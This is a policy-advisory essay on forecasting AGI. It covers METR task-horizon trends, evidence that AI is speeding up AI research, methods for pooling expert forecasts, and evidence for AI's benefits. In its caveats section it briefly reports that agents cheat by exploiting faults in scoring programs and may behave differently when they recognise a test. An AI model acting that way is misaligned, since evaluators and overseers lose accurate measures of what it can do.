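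The agent then attempts every task six times, and METR fits a curve to the successes and failures. The curve uses the logarithm of human time, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, so the step from one hour to two counts as much as the step from ten to twenty. It can be written as

odds of success = (*h* / *t*)^*k*

where *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the 50% horizon and *k* is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the odds are 1 to 1, or 50 per cent. An 80 per cent chance means odds of 4 to 1, so the 80% horizon is the length at which the formula gives 4.

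If a model has a 50% horizon of 16 hours and *k* equals 1, doubling the length of a task halves the model's odds of success. On a 4-hour task the odds are 16/4, or 4 to 1, which is an 80% chance, so the model's 80% horizon is 4 hours. On a 64-hour task the odds are 1 to 4, a 20% chance.

People often misread the measure. A 16-hour horizon means that an agent succeeds on about half of the tasks that take people 16 hours. The agent itself usually finishes several times faster. That success rate is an average that varies widely between tasks. When METR ran GPT-5 on tasks close to its horizon, the model always solved about a third of them, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An office whose work resembles the tasks it never solved would gain nothing by rerunning the model.

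### The latest measurements

| Model | Date | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | May 2026 (date of METR's entry) | at least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |

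METR warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, so the last value is best read as a minimum. METR's update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), used much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Its full title adds that the capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports METR's finding that some abilities are still growing exponentially, but that models are weaker at tasks that require judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the tests useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

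The estimated speed of growth depends on the period measured. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR (2026) confirmed that figure with a larger set of tasks, but found a doubling time of 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for those since 2024. The choice of tasks also affects the estimate, as the old set had given 165 days for the period since 2023. Newsroom America gives a doubling time of about four months, which is within the range of METR's estimates.

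The Epoch index gives a similar speed. The writer Ramez Naam reports in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that, among the models METR has tested, each doubling of the 80% horizon has corresponded to a gain of about five index points. At that ratio, a gain of 14 points a year would mean the horizon doubles every 4.3 months, and a gain of 16.4 points a year would mean it doubles every 3.7 months. This agreement is only mildly reassuring, since both measures depend heavily on tidy tasks with clear answers.

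### From 16 hours to a working month

A full-time employee works about 167 hours a month. To get from 16 hours to 167, the horizon has to grow by a factor of 10.4, or about 3.4 doublings (log₂ 10.4 ≈ 3.4). That would take about 10 months if the horizon doubles every 89 days, 14 months if it doubles every four months, and 24 months if it doubles every seven months.

The same calculation works for both ends of METR's interval and for the 80% horizon, which Naam puts at 4 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. METR found that the 50% and 80% horizons grow at similar rates.

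| Starting point | Doublings needed | Months at 89 days | Months at 4 months | Months at 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8.5 hours (low end) | 4.3 | 13 | 17 | 30 |
| 16 hours | 3.4 | 10 | 14 | 24 |
| 55 hours (high end) | 1.6 | 5 | 6 | 11 |
| 4 hours (80% success) | 5.4 | 16 | 22 | 38 |

The waits run from May 2026, when METR published the measurement. The shortest ended in October 2026 and the longest ends in July 2029. That range is too wide to schedule by, but a minister can use it to sort decisions by how long they take to carry out. If officials started in December 2026, a law that takes three years to draft, pass and bring into force would take effect after AI reached the month-long task in all twelve cases. A monitoring scheme that takes six months to set up would be ready in June 2027, in time for seven of them. The twelve cases are not equally likely, and all of them assume that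 the trend continues.

That assumption has held up fairly well so far. In January 2026 the researcher Ajeya Cotra, who has since joined METR, guessed that the best 50% horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with only a one in five chance of it being below 15 hours. By March she considered her software forecasts much too conservative, because Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*).

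The fastest rates also probably overstate how quickly AI was improving. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold jumps. The leading models passed through the easy stretch between 2023 and early 2025, which probably explains some of the rapid growth in those years.

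Even a model that could do a month of programming might be far from AGI. METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all paid tasks. If the horizon in some occupation is a hundredth of the one in software, reaching software's current level would take 6.6 doublings, or about two years at the four-month rate and almost four at the seven-month rate. If AGI means excellence in every occupation, it won't arrive until the slowest one gets there. Experts' dates for AGI also depend on guesses about this lag, which no benchmark measures well.

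### What the measurements miss

Some errors make AI look better than it is. Developers train models on internet text, which can include the answers to public benchmarks, so a model may remember a solution instead of working it out. METR keeps tasks private and tests open models only through providers that retain no data. But Bengio and colleagues warned that developers sometimes tune their models to do well on benchmarks in ways that don't carry over to real use, and keeping tasks private doesn't prevent that alone.

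Agents also cheat, for example by exploiting a fault in the scoring program instead of doing the task. METR checks its runs for cheating with software and by hand, and several people review the suspicious ones before it finalises the score. In January it also removed or rewrote tasks that were easy to cheat on. Agents that cheat more subtly, or that recognise a test and behave differently, would be harder to catch.

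The test set-up can raise or lower a result. An agent needs software that gives it instructions and tools, and METR changed the software it uses in the same update. On identical tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was 122 minutes with the old software and 164 with the new, while OpenAI's o3 went from 94 minutes to 78. Much of the difference may be due to chance, although METR did find that o3 scored significantly better with the old software. Changing the tasks had a larger effect in one case, raising GPT-5's horizon from 138 minutes to 214.

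The shortage of long tasks matters more now that models are so strong. Only 31 of METR's 228 tasks in January took eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those. If a model solves most of the hardest tasks, there is almost no data to determine the upper end of the curve, which is why the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 could run from 5 to 66 hours. METR's David Rein wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it" (quoted in Lee, 2026, *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*).

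The human timings are uncertain too. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a blog post by ErnestScribbler (2026), recalculated the results with this uncertainty included. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version, but a consistent error in the timings could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. At four months per doubling, that would shift every date in the table by about five months. ErnestScribbler couldn't check whether METR had given the harder tasks to more skilled people, which could also distort the doubling time.

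The largest gap is between METR's tasks, which are self-contained and have a clear finish, and ordinary jobs. Real work depends on colleagues, half-remembered conversations and changing goals, and people may disagree about whether it was done well. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result instead of a program scoring it. METR timed people who were new to the project, so a task it rates at two hours may take an experienced employee far less time.

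### Is AI speeding up AI research?

If AI systems do more of the research that produces better AI systems, the doubling time could shrink, and progress would be faster than the table above projects. The best data on this come from the companies that build these systems.

*Research acceleration* (2026), an update OpenAI published in November, reports how often coding agents completed its researchers' tasks on their own. Success rose from 23 per cent in March to 46 per cent in October on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours. The agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25 per cent at writing the code that runs finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reported that researchers still had to supervise the agents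 closely, because work that looked complete could contain mistakes that took a lot of correcting. According to a Russian article, staff mostly credited people with the main ideas behind OpenAI's newest models.

METR's formula allows a comparison between these results and the benchmark. If the tasks in the two groups typically take 2.8 and 5.7 hours, OpenAI's percentages imply a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October. That is a doubling every five months, which is within the range of METR's rates but starts from a far lower point. If that rate continued, OpenAI's agents would reach month-long tasks around the middle of 2029. The 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes in March to 16 in October, and a change of one percentage point in the March figures would erase that rise. These estimates are rough because each curve has only two points, but they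 suggest that agents are succeeding at longer tasks more often without becoming much more dependable on short ones.

Naam used more detailed data and came to a similar conclusion. He put the 80% horizon on real work at about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after allowing for unclear instructions and broken tools, and about 9 minutes at Google. Estimates based on benchmarks were 33 and 41 times as long. Part of this gap comes from METR's use of people who are new to a project, who may take up to ten times as long as an expert in that field, but at least a threefold difference remains. OpenAI cautions that its staff may have given the agents different tasks as the models improved. If the new tasks were harder, the percentages understate the progress.

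The strongest claim of acceleration is still METR's estimate, from an 11-week investigation, that Anthropic's pace has doubled compared with March 2024 to October 2025. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR would not be surprised if the true speed-up were 1.3 or 3 times. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training was not the cause. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reported that METR attributed about 80 per cent of the current speed-up to the use of AI, but called that share very uncertain.

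Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR itself pointed out weaknesses in what remains. The index covers tasks that are easy to verify, and progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the latest year look better by comparison. Staff told METR in informal polls that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR treated this as very weak evidence. A programmer who writes code 12 times as fast may still wait just as long for an experiment to finish.

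Critics offer other explanations. Naam argued that much of Anthropic's public acceleration came from catching up with its rivals, and cited an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which higher spending and other inputs appear to explain much of it. Rodriguez, discussing METR's findings in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, replied that a hiring spree or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration but can't explain why it lasted. Judging by the index figures, progress at the frontier as a whole has accelerated much less than at Anthropic. Its pace rose only 17 per cent, from 14 to 16.4 points a year. However, METR's data included three unreleased Anthropic models, and an index of public models would miss any acceleration that had not yet shown up in the company's releases.

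A controlled experiment would help settle the matter, but such experiments have become harder to run. Researchers used to time developers working with and without AI. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), many developers now have agents working on several tasks at once, which makes the time spent on any one task hard to interpret.

AI is probably speeding up AI research, since both companies' data point that way and METR saw more evidence than the public can. The size of the effect is much less certain, and this already matters for policy. Anthropic has promised stronger security and monitoring by the time AI lets it make two years of progress in one. METR's central estimate is right at that threshold and its range extends well to either side, so the public evidence can't show whether Anthropic has crossed it.

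### An answer an adviser could sign

> Nobody can give a reliable date for AGI, and experts disagree about what would count. The length of well-defined software tasks that leading AI systems can complete with a 50% success rate has doubled every three to seven months. If that continues, they will probably complete such tasks a month long by late 2028, and they may already do so. Completing them reliably would take longer, and these systems do much worse on ordinary, untidy work. AI is probably speeding up AI research, but companies hold most of the evidence. Measures that take more than two years to prepare could come too late. We will review this assessment in six months.

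## Using the judgement of experts who disagree

Trends in test results suggest when AI systems may be able to finish a month-long software project, but they don't show how far AI progress in other occupations lags behind progress in software, or whether AGI needs a method that nobody has invented. Governments have to ask experts about questions like these, but should do so only where there is no better evidence.

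The way officials ask experts also affects the answers they get. If they ask each expert in turn at a meeting, the most senior tends to speak first and the others tend to move towards her answer, so twelve experts may provide little more than one opinion. Researchers have developed several ways to avoid this.

### How to question a panel

For example, the health minister who is considering compulsory safety tests needs to know how much AI models will help beginners with laboratory work by July 2030. The panel should include people who know laboratory work, people who know the models, and a few *superforecasters*, who have the best records in forecasting contests, which are mostly about world politics.

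The choice of experts can affect a panel's answer. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) surveyed people in AI and robotics who didn't specialise in AGI, on the theory that AGI specialists might be inclined to expect AGI early. Salvaggio similarly argues that few students train for work they think is impossible.

All the panellists answer the same written question alone, then exchange reasons and estimate again. In the *Delphi method* they do this anonymously and usually in writing. Anonymity makes it easier to contradict a famous colleague, or to change one's mind without embarrassment. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* describes a study in which MIT researchers asked 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 AI risks, in three rounds in late 2025. Between rounds the experts saw their peers' reasoning.

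The *IDEA method* (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) lets experts talk to each other. Each expert first looks into the question and writes down a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value and a best guess. The group then discusses the differences, with a facilitator who draws out the quieter members. Everyone then makes a second private estimate, without having to agree, and the organiser averages these estimates. Much of the benefit comes from finding out that two people read the question differently, or that one expert knew something the others didn't.

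Both methods usually count every expert equally. *Cooke's method* gives more weight to experts who do well on test questions from the same field, whose answers the organiser knows or will soon learn. Suppose each expert answers 20 of these questions with a range, and is 90 per cent sure of each range. The truth should fall outside about two of the 20. An expert who misses nine is badly overconfident and gets almost no weight, because a well-calibrated expert would miss that many by chance less than once in 10,000 tries. An expert who never misses because his ranges run from 0 to 100 per cent also gets little weight, since the method favours narrower ranges, which are more informative.

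A panel can also answer conditional questions. In the pilot study in METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025), 8 specialists in AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters estimated how much progress would speed up, and how that would affect society, under several hypothetical conditions. If one of the conditions comes true, an adviser can use such answers to revise a forecast without consulting the panel again.

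### What the best-known forecasts predict

Four forecasts come up most often in debates about AGI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes the newest large panel. The institute questioned AI scientists, people from industry, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters between 20 April and 11 May 2026. AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed authors at leading AI conferences since 2016. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the group ran its latest round in December 2024 but did not publish it until September 2026.

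The AI Futures Project is a small team that builds mathematical models of AI progress. Its newest forecast is in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), from 10 November. Metaculus is a website where anyone can make forecasts. Its list of AGI questions from 26 July 2026 shows the combined answer of about 1,900 people.

| Who forecasts | What has to happen | On what condition | Even chance by |
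|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | AI beats the 90th-percentile professional at 90% or more of useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for at most five times the cost of human labour | Most of the panel agrees before 2100 that this has happened | 2050 |
| The same, superforecasters | The same | The same | 2047 |
| AI Impacts, "every task" | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | Nothing disrupts science (wording of the 2023 round) | 2042 |
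| AI Impacts, "every occupation" | Machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply | The same | 2098 |
| Lifland and colleagues | A company would choose AI researchers alone over the world's best human researchers without AI | No substantial deliberate slowdown | 2027 |
| Metaculus | One system passes several tests, including a long Turing test (posing as a human in conversation) and assembling a model car | None | October 2032 |

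The dates are up to 71 years apart, partly because they refer to different events. The 2027 date covers only AI research. Metaculus's definition requires some physical skill, which the institute's definition leaves out.

The condition attached to the 2050 date matters as much as the definition of AGI. The institute's median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and the median date if it does agree is 2050. The overall chance of AGI by 2050 is therefore about 0.8 × 0.5, or 40 per cent. It reaches 50 per cent when the conditional chance reaches 62.5 per cent. The experts put the conditional chance at 50 per cent for 2050 and 75 per cent for 2065, so a straight line between them puts that point in the late 2050s. These figures are rough, because the two medians may come from different people, but telling a minister that "experts expect AGI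 by 2050" would misstate what the experts said.

Differences in wording explain only some of the disagreement. Lifland and colleagues also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Such AI would come close to meeting the institute's definition, but the institute's experts put the chance by 2039 at only about 20 per cent (25 per cent times 0.8). The institute did its survey six months before METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed, and some panellists have probably revised their estimates since. I would be surprised if those revisions closed the whole gap.

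Prediction markets pool opinions through prices. If a contract that pays $1 when something happens sells for 30 cents, the traders together put the chance at about 30 per cent. This reading of the price is unreliable for distant dates. At 4 per cent interest, a dollar paid at the end of 2040 is worth about 58 cents today, so a price of 30 cents would imply a chance of about 52 per cent, unless the market pays interest on stakes. And a trader who thinks AGI will make money worthless has no reason to bet that AGI will arrive.

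AI systems have become good forecasters. One won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time in September 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. An adviser can therefore get a cheap second opinion on many questions. But ministers often want to know what would happen if they passed a law. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI systems did significantly worse on such conditional questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year ago.

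### How earlier forecasts turned out

Recent forecasts have mostly underestimated how quickly AI abilities would improve. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) describes a 2022 tournament in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts deliberated in four stages over four months. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, an outcome to which the superforecasters had given a 2.3 per cent chance and the experts 8.6 per cent (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025).

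AI nearly reached one of the 2026 panel's year-end forecasts while the survey was still open. The experts' median forecast for the longest 80% time horizon by the end of the year was 3.4 hours, and METR published a measurement of 3.1 hours on 8 May.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored several groups' forecasts, including his own, over 18 months. Superforecasters and the public were furthest off, AI experts did better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd forecast a best score of 32 per cent by the end of 2026 on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, but the best score reached 94 per cent in September. However, he and most other forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on economic output or employment.

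These misses aren't independent, so they don't justify moving every AGI date earlier. Todd traces many of his to one judgement, about whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, and anyone who got that wrong would have missed on a dozen benchmarks at once. AI is also improving faster on benchmarks than on other parts of the problem. The record therefore gives good reason to distrust slow forecasts of test scores, but less reason to distrust slow forecasts of AI that can replace a whole profession.

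Superforecasters' poor results are less surprising given that their skill was measured over months and AGI forecasts cover decades. A 2015 study cited by Hindustan Times found that they could judge events 300 days away as reliably as ordinary forecasters judged events 60 days away.

The AI Futures Project has found reasons to doubt its own model. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for AI that could replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) conceded in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it was unclear what time horizon such an AI would need. Three months later, they calculated from METR's report that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast. The most aggressive version of their August model had given that less than a 4 per cent chance. Either something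 unlikely happened, the model was wrong, or METR's estimate is too high. They examined several explanations without reaching a firm conclusion.

Zvi writes in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Lifland moved his own middle estimate for when an AI will surpass human researchers from about 2030 to 2027, mainly because of that report. Zvi thinks the chance of it happening in 2027 is somewhat under half. The team deserves credit for showing its working, but forecasts that rely on the same report are weaker evidence than the same number of independent ones.

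Older surveys are harder to score. In a survey of 170 people that Müller and Bostrom published in 2014, the median respondent gave human-level AI a 10 per cent chance of arriving by 2022. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reported that its respondents gave machines a 10 per cent chance of outdoing people at every task within nine years. Both dates have passed and neither event has happened, but this doesn't refute either forecast, because something with a 10 per cent chance usually doesn't happen.

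### Three experts, one number

Suppose three experts put the chance of an event at 2, 20 and 60 per cent. An adviser who needs one figure can combine these estimates in at least three ways.

The *mean* is (2 + 20 + 60) / 3, or about 27 per cent. The *median*, the middle answer, is 20 per cent. The third method uses *odds*, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't:

2% → 2/98 ≈ 0.0204  
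20% → 20/80 = 0.25  
60% → 60/40 = 1.5

The *geometric mean of the odds* is the cube root of their product:

(0.0204 × 0.25 × 1.5)^(1/3) ≈ 0.197

To turn odds back into a probability, divide them by one plus themselves. 0.197 / 1.197 is about 16 per cent.

The mean makes sense if one of the three experts has the right model of the world and the adviser does not know which. It can never fall below a third of the highest answer, so one very high answer is enough to keep it high. The median makes sense if extreme answers may be mistakes, because it does not depend on how extreme they are. If the third expert had said 99 per cent, the median would still be 20, while the mean would rise to 40.

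Averaging the odds treats each answer as a measure of how strongly that expert's evidence favours one outcome. If all three experts learn the same new fact and revise their estimates correctly, the adviser gets the same result whether she pools before or after the revision. The drawback is that the method is sensitive to answers close to zero. If the first expert had said 0.01 per cent instead of 2, the pooled figure would fall from 16 per cent to about 3, though the mean of the three probabilities would hardly change. If even one expert says "impossible", the pooled figure is zero.

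Cooke's method takes a weighted mean of the experts' estimates, with weights based on how well each expert answers a set of test questions. If the cautious expert received 60 per cent of the weight, the middle one 30 and the alarmed one 10, the result would be about 13 per cent. With the weights reversed, it would be 42 per cent. The result therefore depends heavily on the choice of test questions. Questions about benchmark scores would currently favour people who expect fast progress, and nobody knows whether those people are also better at predicting when AGI will arrive.

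I would give the minister both the median and the range, as in "about 20 per cent, with answers from 2 to 60". Samotsvety (2024), a group of forecasters, did something similar for one kind of accidental biological or chemical catastrophe, pooling answers of 10, 2 and 0.8 per cent into 2.6 per cent and printing the range next to it. The spread is too large a part of the uncertainty to leave out. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that disagreement between experts accounted for roughly half the variation in their forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty for the other half.

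Sometimes a pooled estimate matches no expert's opinion. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, a worried group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 per cent, and a sceptical group put it at 0.12 per cent. Their mean is 10 per cent, and the geometric mean of the odds gives 1.7 per cent. An adviser who reported only one of these averages would hide the most important fact about the forecasters, that they had split into two camps.

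### Wording, silence and salaries

The strangest result in the AI Impacts survey is the 56-year gap between its date for machines doing every task better than people (2042) and its date for machines doing every occupation better (2098). An occupation is made up of tasks, so the second date should be no later than the first. The researchers don't know why the gap is so large, according to Portfolio, though differences in definition and in how they asked the questions may explain part of it. The gap was even bigger in the previous round. An adviser with a large enough panel can test whether wording affects the answers by giving half the panel one wording and half the other.

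Definitions can distort the results just as much. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that in October 2026 Cybernews asked 103 researchers about AI that performs a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, and 22.3 per cent said it already existed. "Catastrophe" could mean $100 billion in losses in the MIT study, but in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* it means the death of more than a tenth of the world's population.

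Even careful organisers can misreport forecasts. In an earlier wave of its panel, the Forecasting Research Institute asked what share of panellists in 2030 would say that AI progress had been "rapid", then reported the answers as the probability of rapid progress. titotal's *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* shows that these are different quantities. A forecaster might give rapid progress a 20 per cent chance, and expect 90 per cent of the panel to say it had happened if it did and 5 per cent to say so if it didn't. The share she expects on average would then be 22 per cent, but the most likely share would be 5 per cent. The institute corrected its report, as the comments on its *Introducing LEAP* record, but maintained that its main findings stood.

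Better wording can't fix a low response rate. AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations and got 2,052 replies, of which it analysed 1,580. The response rate was 10 per cent, about half the rate in 2016. People who worry about AI, or people who are enthusiastic about it, may be more willing to fill in a long questionnaire on the subject. In the 2023 round most groups of researchers responded at similar rates, which is mildly reassuring, but nobody can compare the opinions of those who replied with those of people who didn't.

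Staff of the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented too, because they now publish less at the conferences from which AI Impacts drew its list. They know most about unreleased systems but also have the most money at stake, since investment in these companies depends heavily on the promise of AGI, as Salvaggio points out. In an interview series by the nonprofit Palisade Research, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind invited viewers to be suspicious of her because a laboratory pays her, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*.

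Leaving such people out would be a mistake, though. On Todd's scoring, someone who expected what company leaders promised within six months to take six to eighteen months would have done well, and better than the superforecasters. An adviser should ask every panellist to declare shares, salaries and research grants, and report the insiders' answers separately so that the minister can see how much those answers change the overall result. Outsiders have interests too, such as the reputation a professor has staked by calling AGI a fantasy for ten years.

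### Are such numbers false precision?

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on neural networks, said in September that a 10 per cent chance of AI killing everyone within a decade "doesn't seem an unreasonable estimate". He also said that "nobody knows how to estimate it", according to International Business Times Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. Critics can fairly question the use of such a figure, because an insurer can base a 0.2 per cent chance of a house fire on past fires, but there are no past arrivals of AGI to count. AI Impacts reports that researchers put the chance of human extinction or a similarly grave loss of power at 18.3 per cent on average, with a median of 10 per cent. The decimal makes the average look like a measurement of the risk, but it is only an average of researchers' judgements.

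Some experts refuse to give an estimate. Svenska Dagbladet, a Swedish newspaper, asked 50 Nordic researchers about the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2050. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that three mathematics professors put the risk at 60 to 80 per cent, others called it low, and a third group said too little was known to estimate it. An adviser should report how many experts refused, because a median of the estimates leaves out those who think guessing is pointless.

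The objection is right about decimals and about any single number given without its range, but it is less convincing as a case for giving no numbers. A minister who decides to do nothing about a danger is treating it as improbable or tolerable, even if she never writes down a figure. Two experts who both call a risk "serious" may have 3 and 40 per cent in mind, and they won't discover this until they have to give figures. Numerical forecasts can also be scored afterwards. Todd could not have shown that the superforecasters were too slow if they had not given figures.

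Scoring works best for questions that resolve within a few years, so the objection still mostly applies to forecasts of AGI in 2050. I would round such a forecast heavily and use it only to see which side of the minister's threshold it falls on. If the experts' answers fall on both sides, pooling them won't settle the matter, and she should look for measures that don't need an agreed forecast.

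## Answering "What would we gain, and who would gain it?"

People who want AGI say it would cure diseases, teach children, improve public services and make countries richer. Nobody can measure the benefits of a system that doesn't exist, so an adviser has to start with what existing AI has achieved. The evidence ranges from large randomised trials to press releases, and ministers often hear both described with equal confidence.

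### How good is the evidence for each benefit?

A randomised trial that measures something people care about, such as illness, gives the most reliable evidence. Experiments that only count output are less reliable, followed in descending order by comparisons of users with similar non-users, users' own estimates of the time they save, and claims by companies that sell AI.

The best evidence of gains is in health. Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women shows that AI improves* (2026) describes a Swedish trial that randomly assigned women to breast screening with or without AI between April 2021 and December 2022. Without AI, two radiologists read every scan, as usual. With AI, a system rated each scan for risk, and most scans then went to only one radiologist. The researchers counted *interval cancers*, which appear between screenings, either because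 radiologists missed them or because they are new. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without.

With about 53,000 women in each group, those rates mean roughly 82 cancers against 93. A difference of eleven could be due to chance, so the trial showed that AI-supported screening was no worse than the usual kind, but not that it prevents interval cancers. According to epocrates' *AI-assisted mammography matches standard double reading in major screening*, AI-supported screening caught 80.5 per cent of the cancers, compared with 73.8 per cent for the usual kind, with no more false alarms. ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026) reports that radiologists also had 44 per cent less reading to do, which may matter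 even more to a health service that can't recruit enough of them. The trial has not shown that fewer women die, and some of the extra cancers found might never have caused harm.

In education, the effect of AI can depend on how pupils use it, and marks earned with its help don't show whether they have learned more. *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* (Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial with nearly a thousand Turkish secondary-school pupils. Some used an ordinary chatbot for mathematics practice. Their practice marks rose by 48 per cent, but in an exam without the chatbot they scored 17 per cent lower than pupils who had never had it. Another group used a version that gave hints instead of answers. Their practice marks rose by 127 per cent, and they did about as well in the exam as pupils who had practised without AI.

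*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* by Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2024) reports one of the largest experiments on office work. Microsoft, Accenture and a third company gave randomly chosen developers an AI tool that suggests code. Across 4,867 developers, those with the tool completed about 26 per cent more pull requests (batches of code changes submitted for review), with a 95 per cent interval of roughly 6 to 46 per cent. Less experienced developers gained the most. The tool was much weaker than today's agents, and the number of pull requests does not measure the quality of the code.

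The evidence for public services is thinner. In late 2024 the British government gave 20,000 officials an AI assistant, and they estimated that it saved them 26 minutes a day. People are poor judges of how much time a tool saves them, and the trial had no comparison group. The Department for Business and Trade evaluated its own use of the assistant and did not find that the time saved had made the department more productive.

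Scientific benefits are hard to measure. The United Nations panel reports that AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, has predicted more than 200 million structures and that over 3 million researchers use it. Those figures show that scientists find it useful, but not how many treatments have come from it. The panel also cites AI-run chemistry laboratories that it says speed up the discovery of materials more than tenfold. In 2023 a team in Berkeley, California reported that such a laboratory had made 41 new compounds in 17 days. Leeman and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, re-examined the data and concluded that the laboratory had discovered no new materials. They thought that about two-thirds of the compounds were probably known ones whose atoms were arranged in a less orderly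 way than the AI had predicted.

| Claimed benefit | Best evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Health | Randomised trial with more than 100,000 women | Counts cancers, not deaths |
| Education | Randomised experiment in schools | The result depends on how pupils use AI |
| Office work | Randomised experiments in companies | Count output, not its value |
| Science | Numbers of users and predictions, laboratory demonstrations | "New" is hard to verify |
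| Public services | Officials' own estimates | No comparison group |
| Growth | Economic models | The answer depends on the inputs |

The screening system and AlphaFold are both narrow AI, and a government could have both without AGI. They are good reasons to fund narrow AI in medicine and biology, but they provide very little evidence about what a country would gain from AGI.

### Why faster work may not make a country richer

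Suppose a programmer spends 30 per cent of her week writing code, and AI lets her do it in half the time, saving her 15 per cent of her week. If an already busy colleague has to check everything she writes, their company won't release its software any sooner. The company gains only if she does something else useful with the time.

In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) looked for such gains across Denmark. They surveyed 25,000 people at 7,000 workplaces, in 11 occupations where chatbots should be especially useful, and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. Even where employers encouraged chatbots, supplied them and trained staff, only 19 per cent of workers said they saved more than an hour a day. Most users spent the saved time on other tasks, and some had new tasks, such as checking what the AI had written. Two years after ChatGPT's launch, chatbot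 users' earnings and hours had not measurably changed compared with those of similar non-users. The estimates rule out average effects larger than 2 per cent.

Pay and hours don't measure output, so some employers may have gained without sharing the gain with workers. Humlum and Vestergaard also point out that firms had to reorganise their work before they benefited from earlier technologies. Their study therefore shows only that users' reports of saved time are a poor guide to what appears in national statistics, not that AI is useless to the economy.

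### From tasks to growth

Economists can estimate the effect on a whole economy with a *task-based model*. In its simplest form:

productivity gain = share of tasks affected × average cost saving

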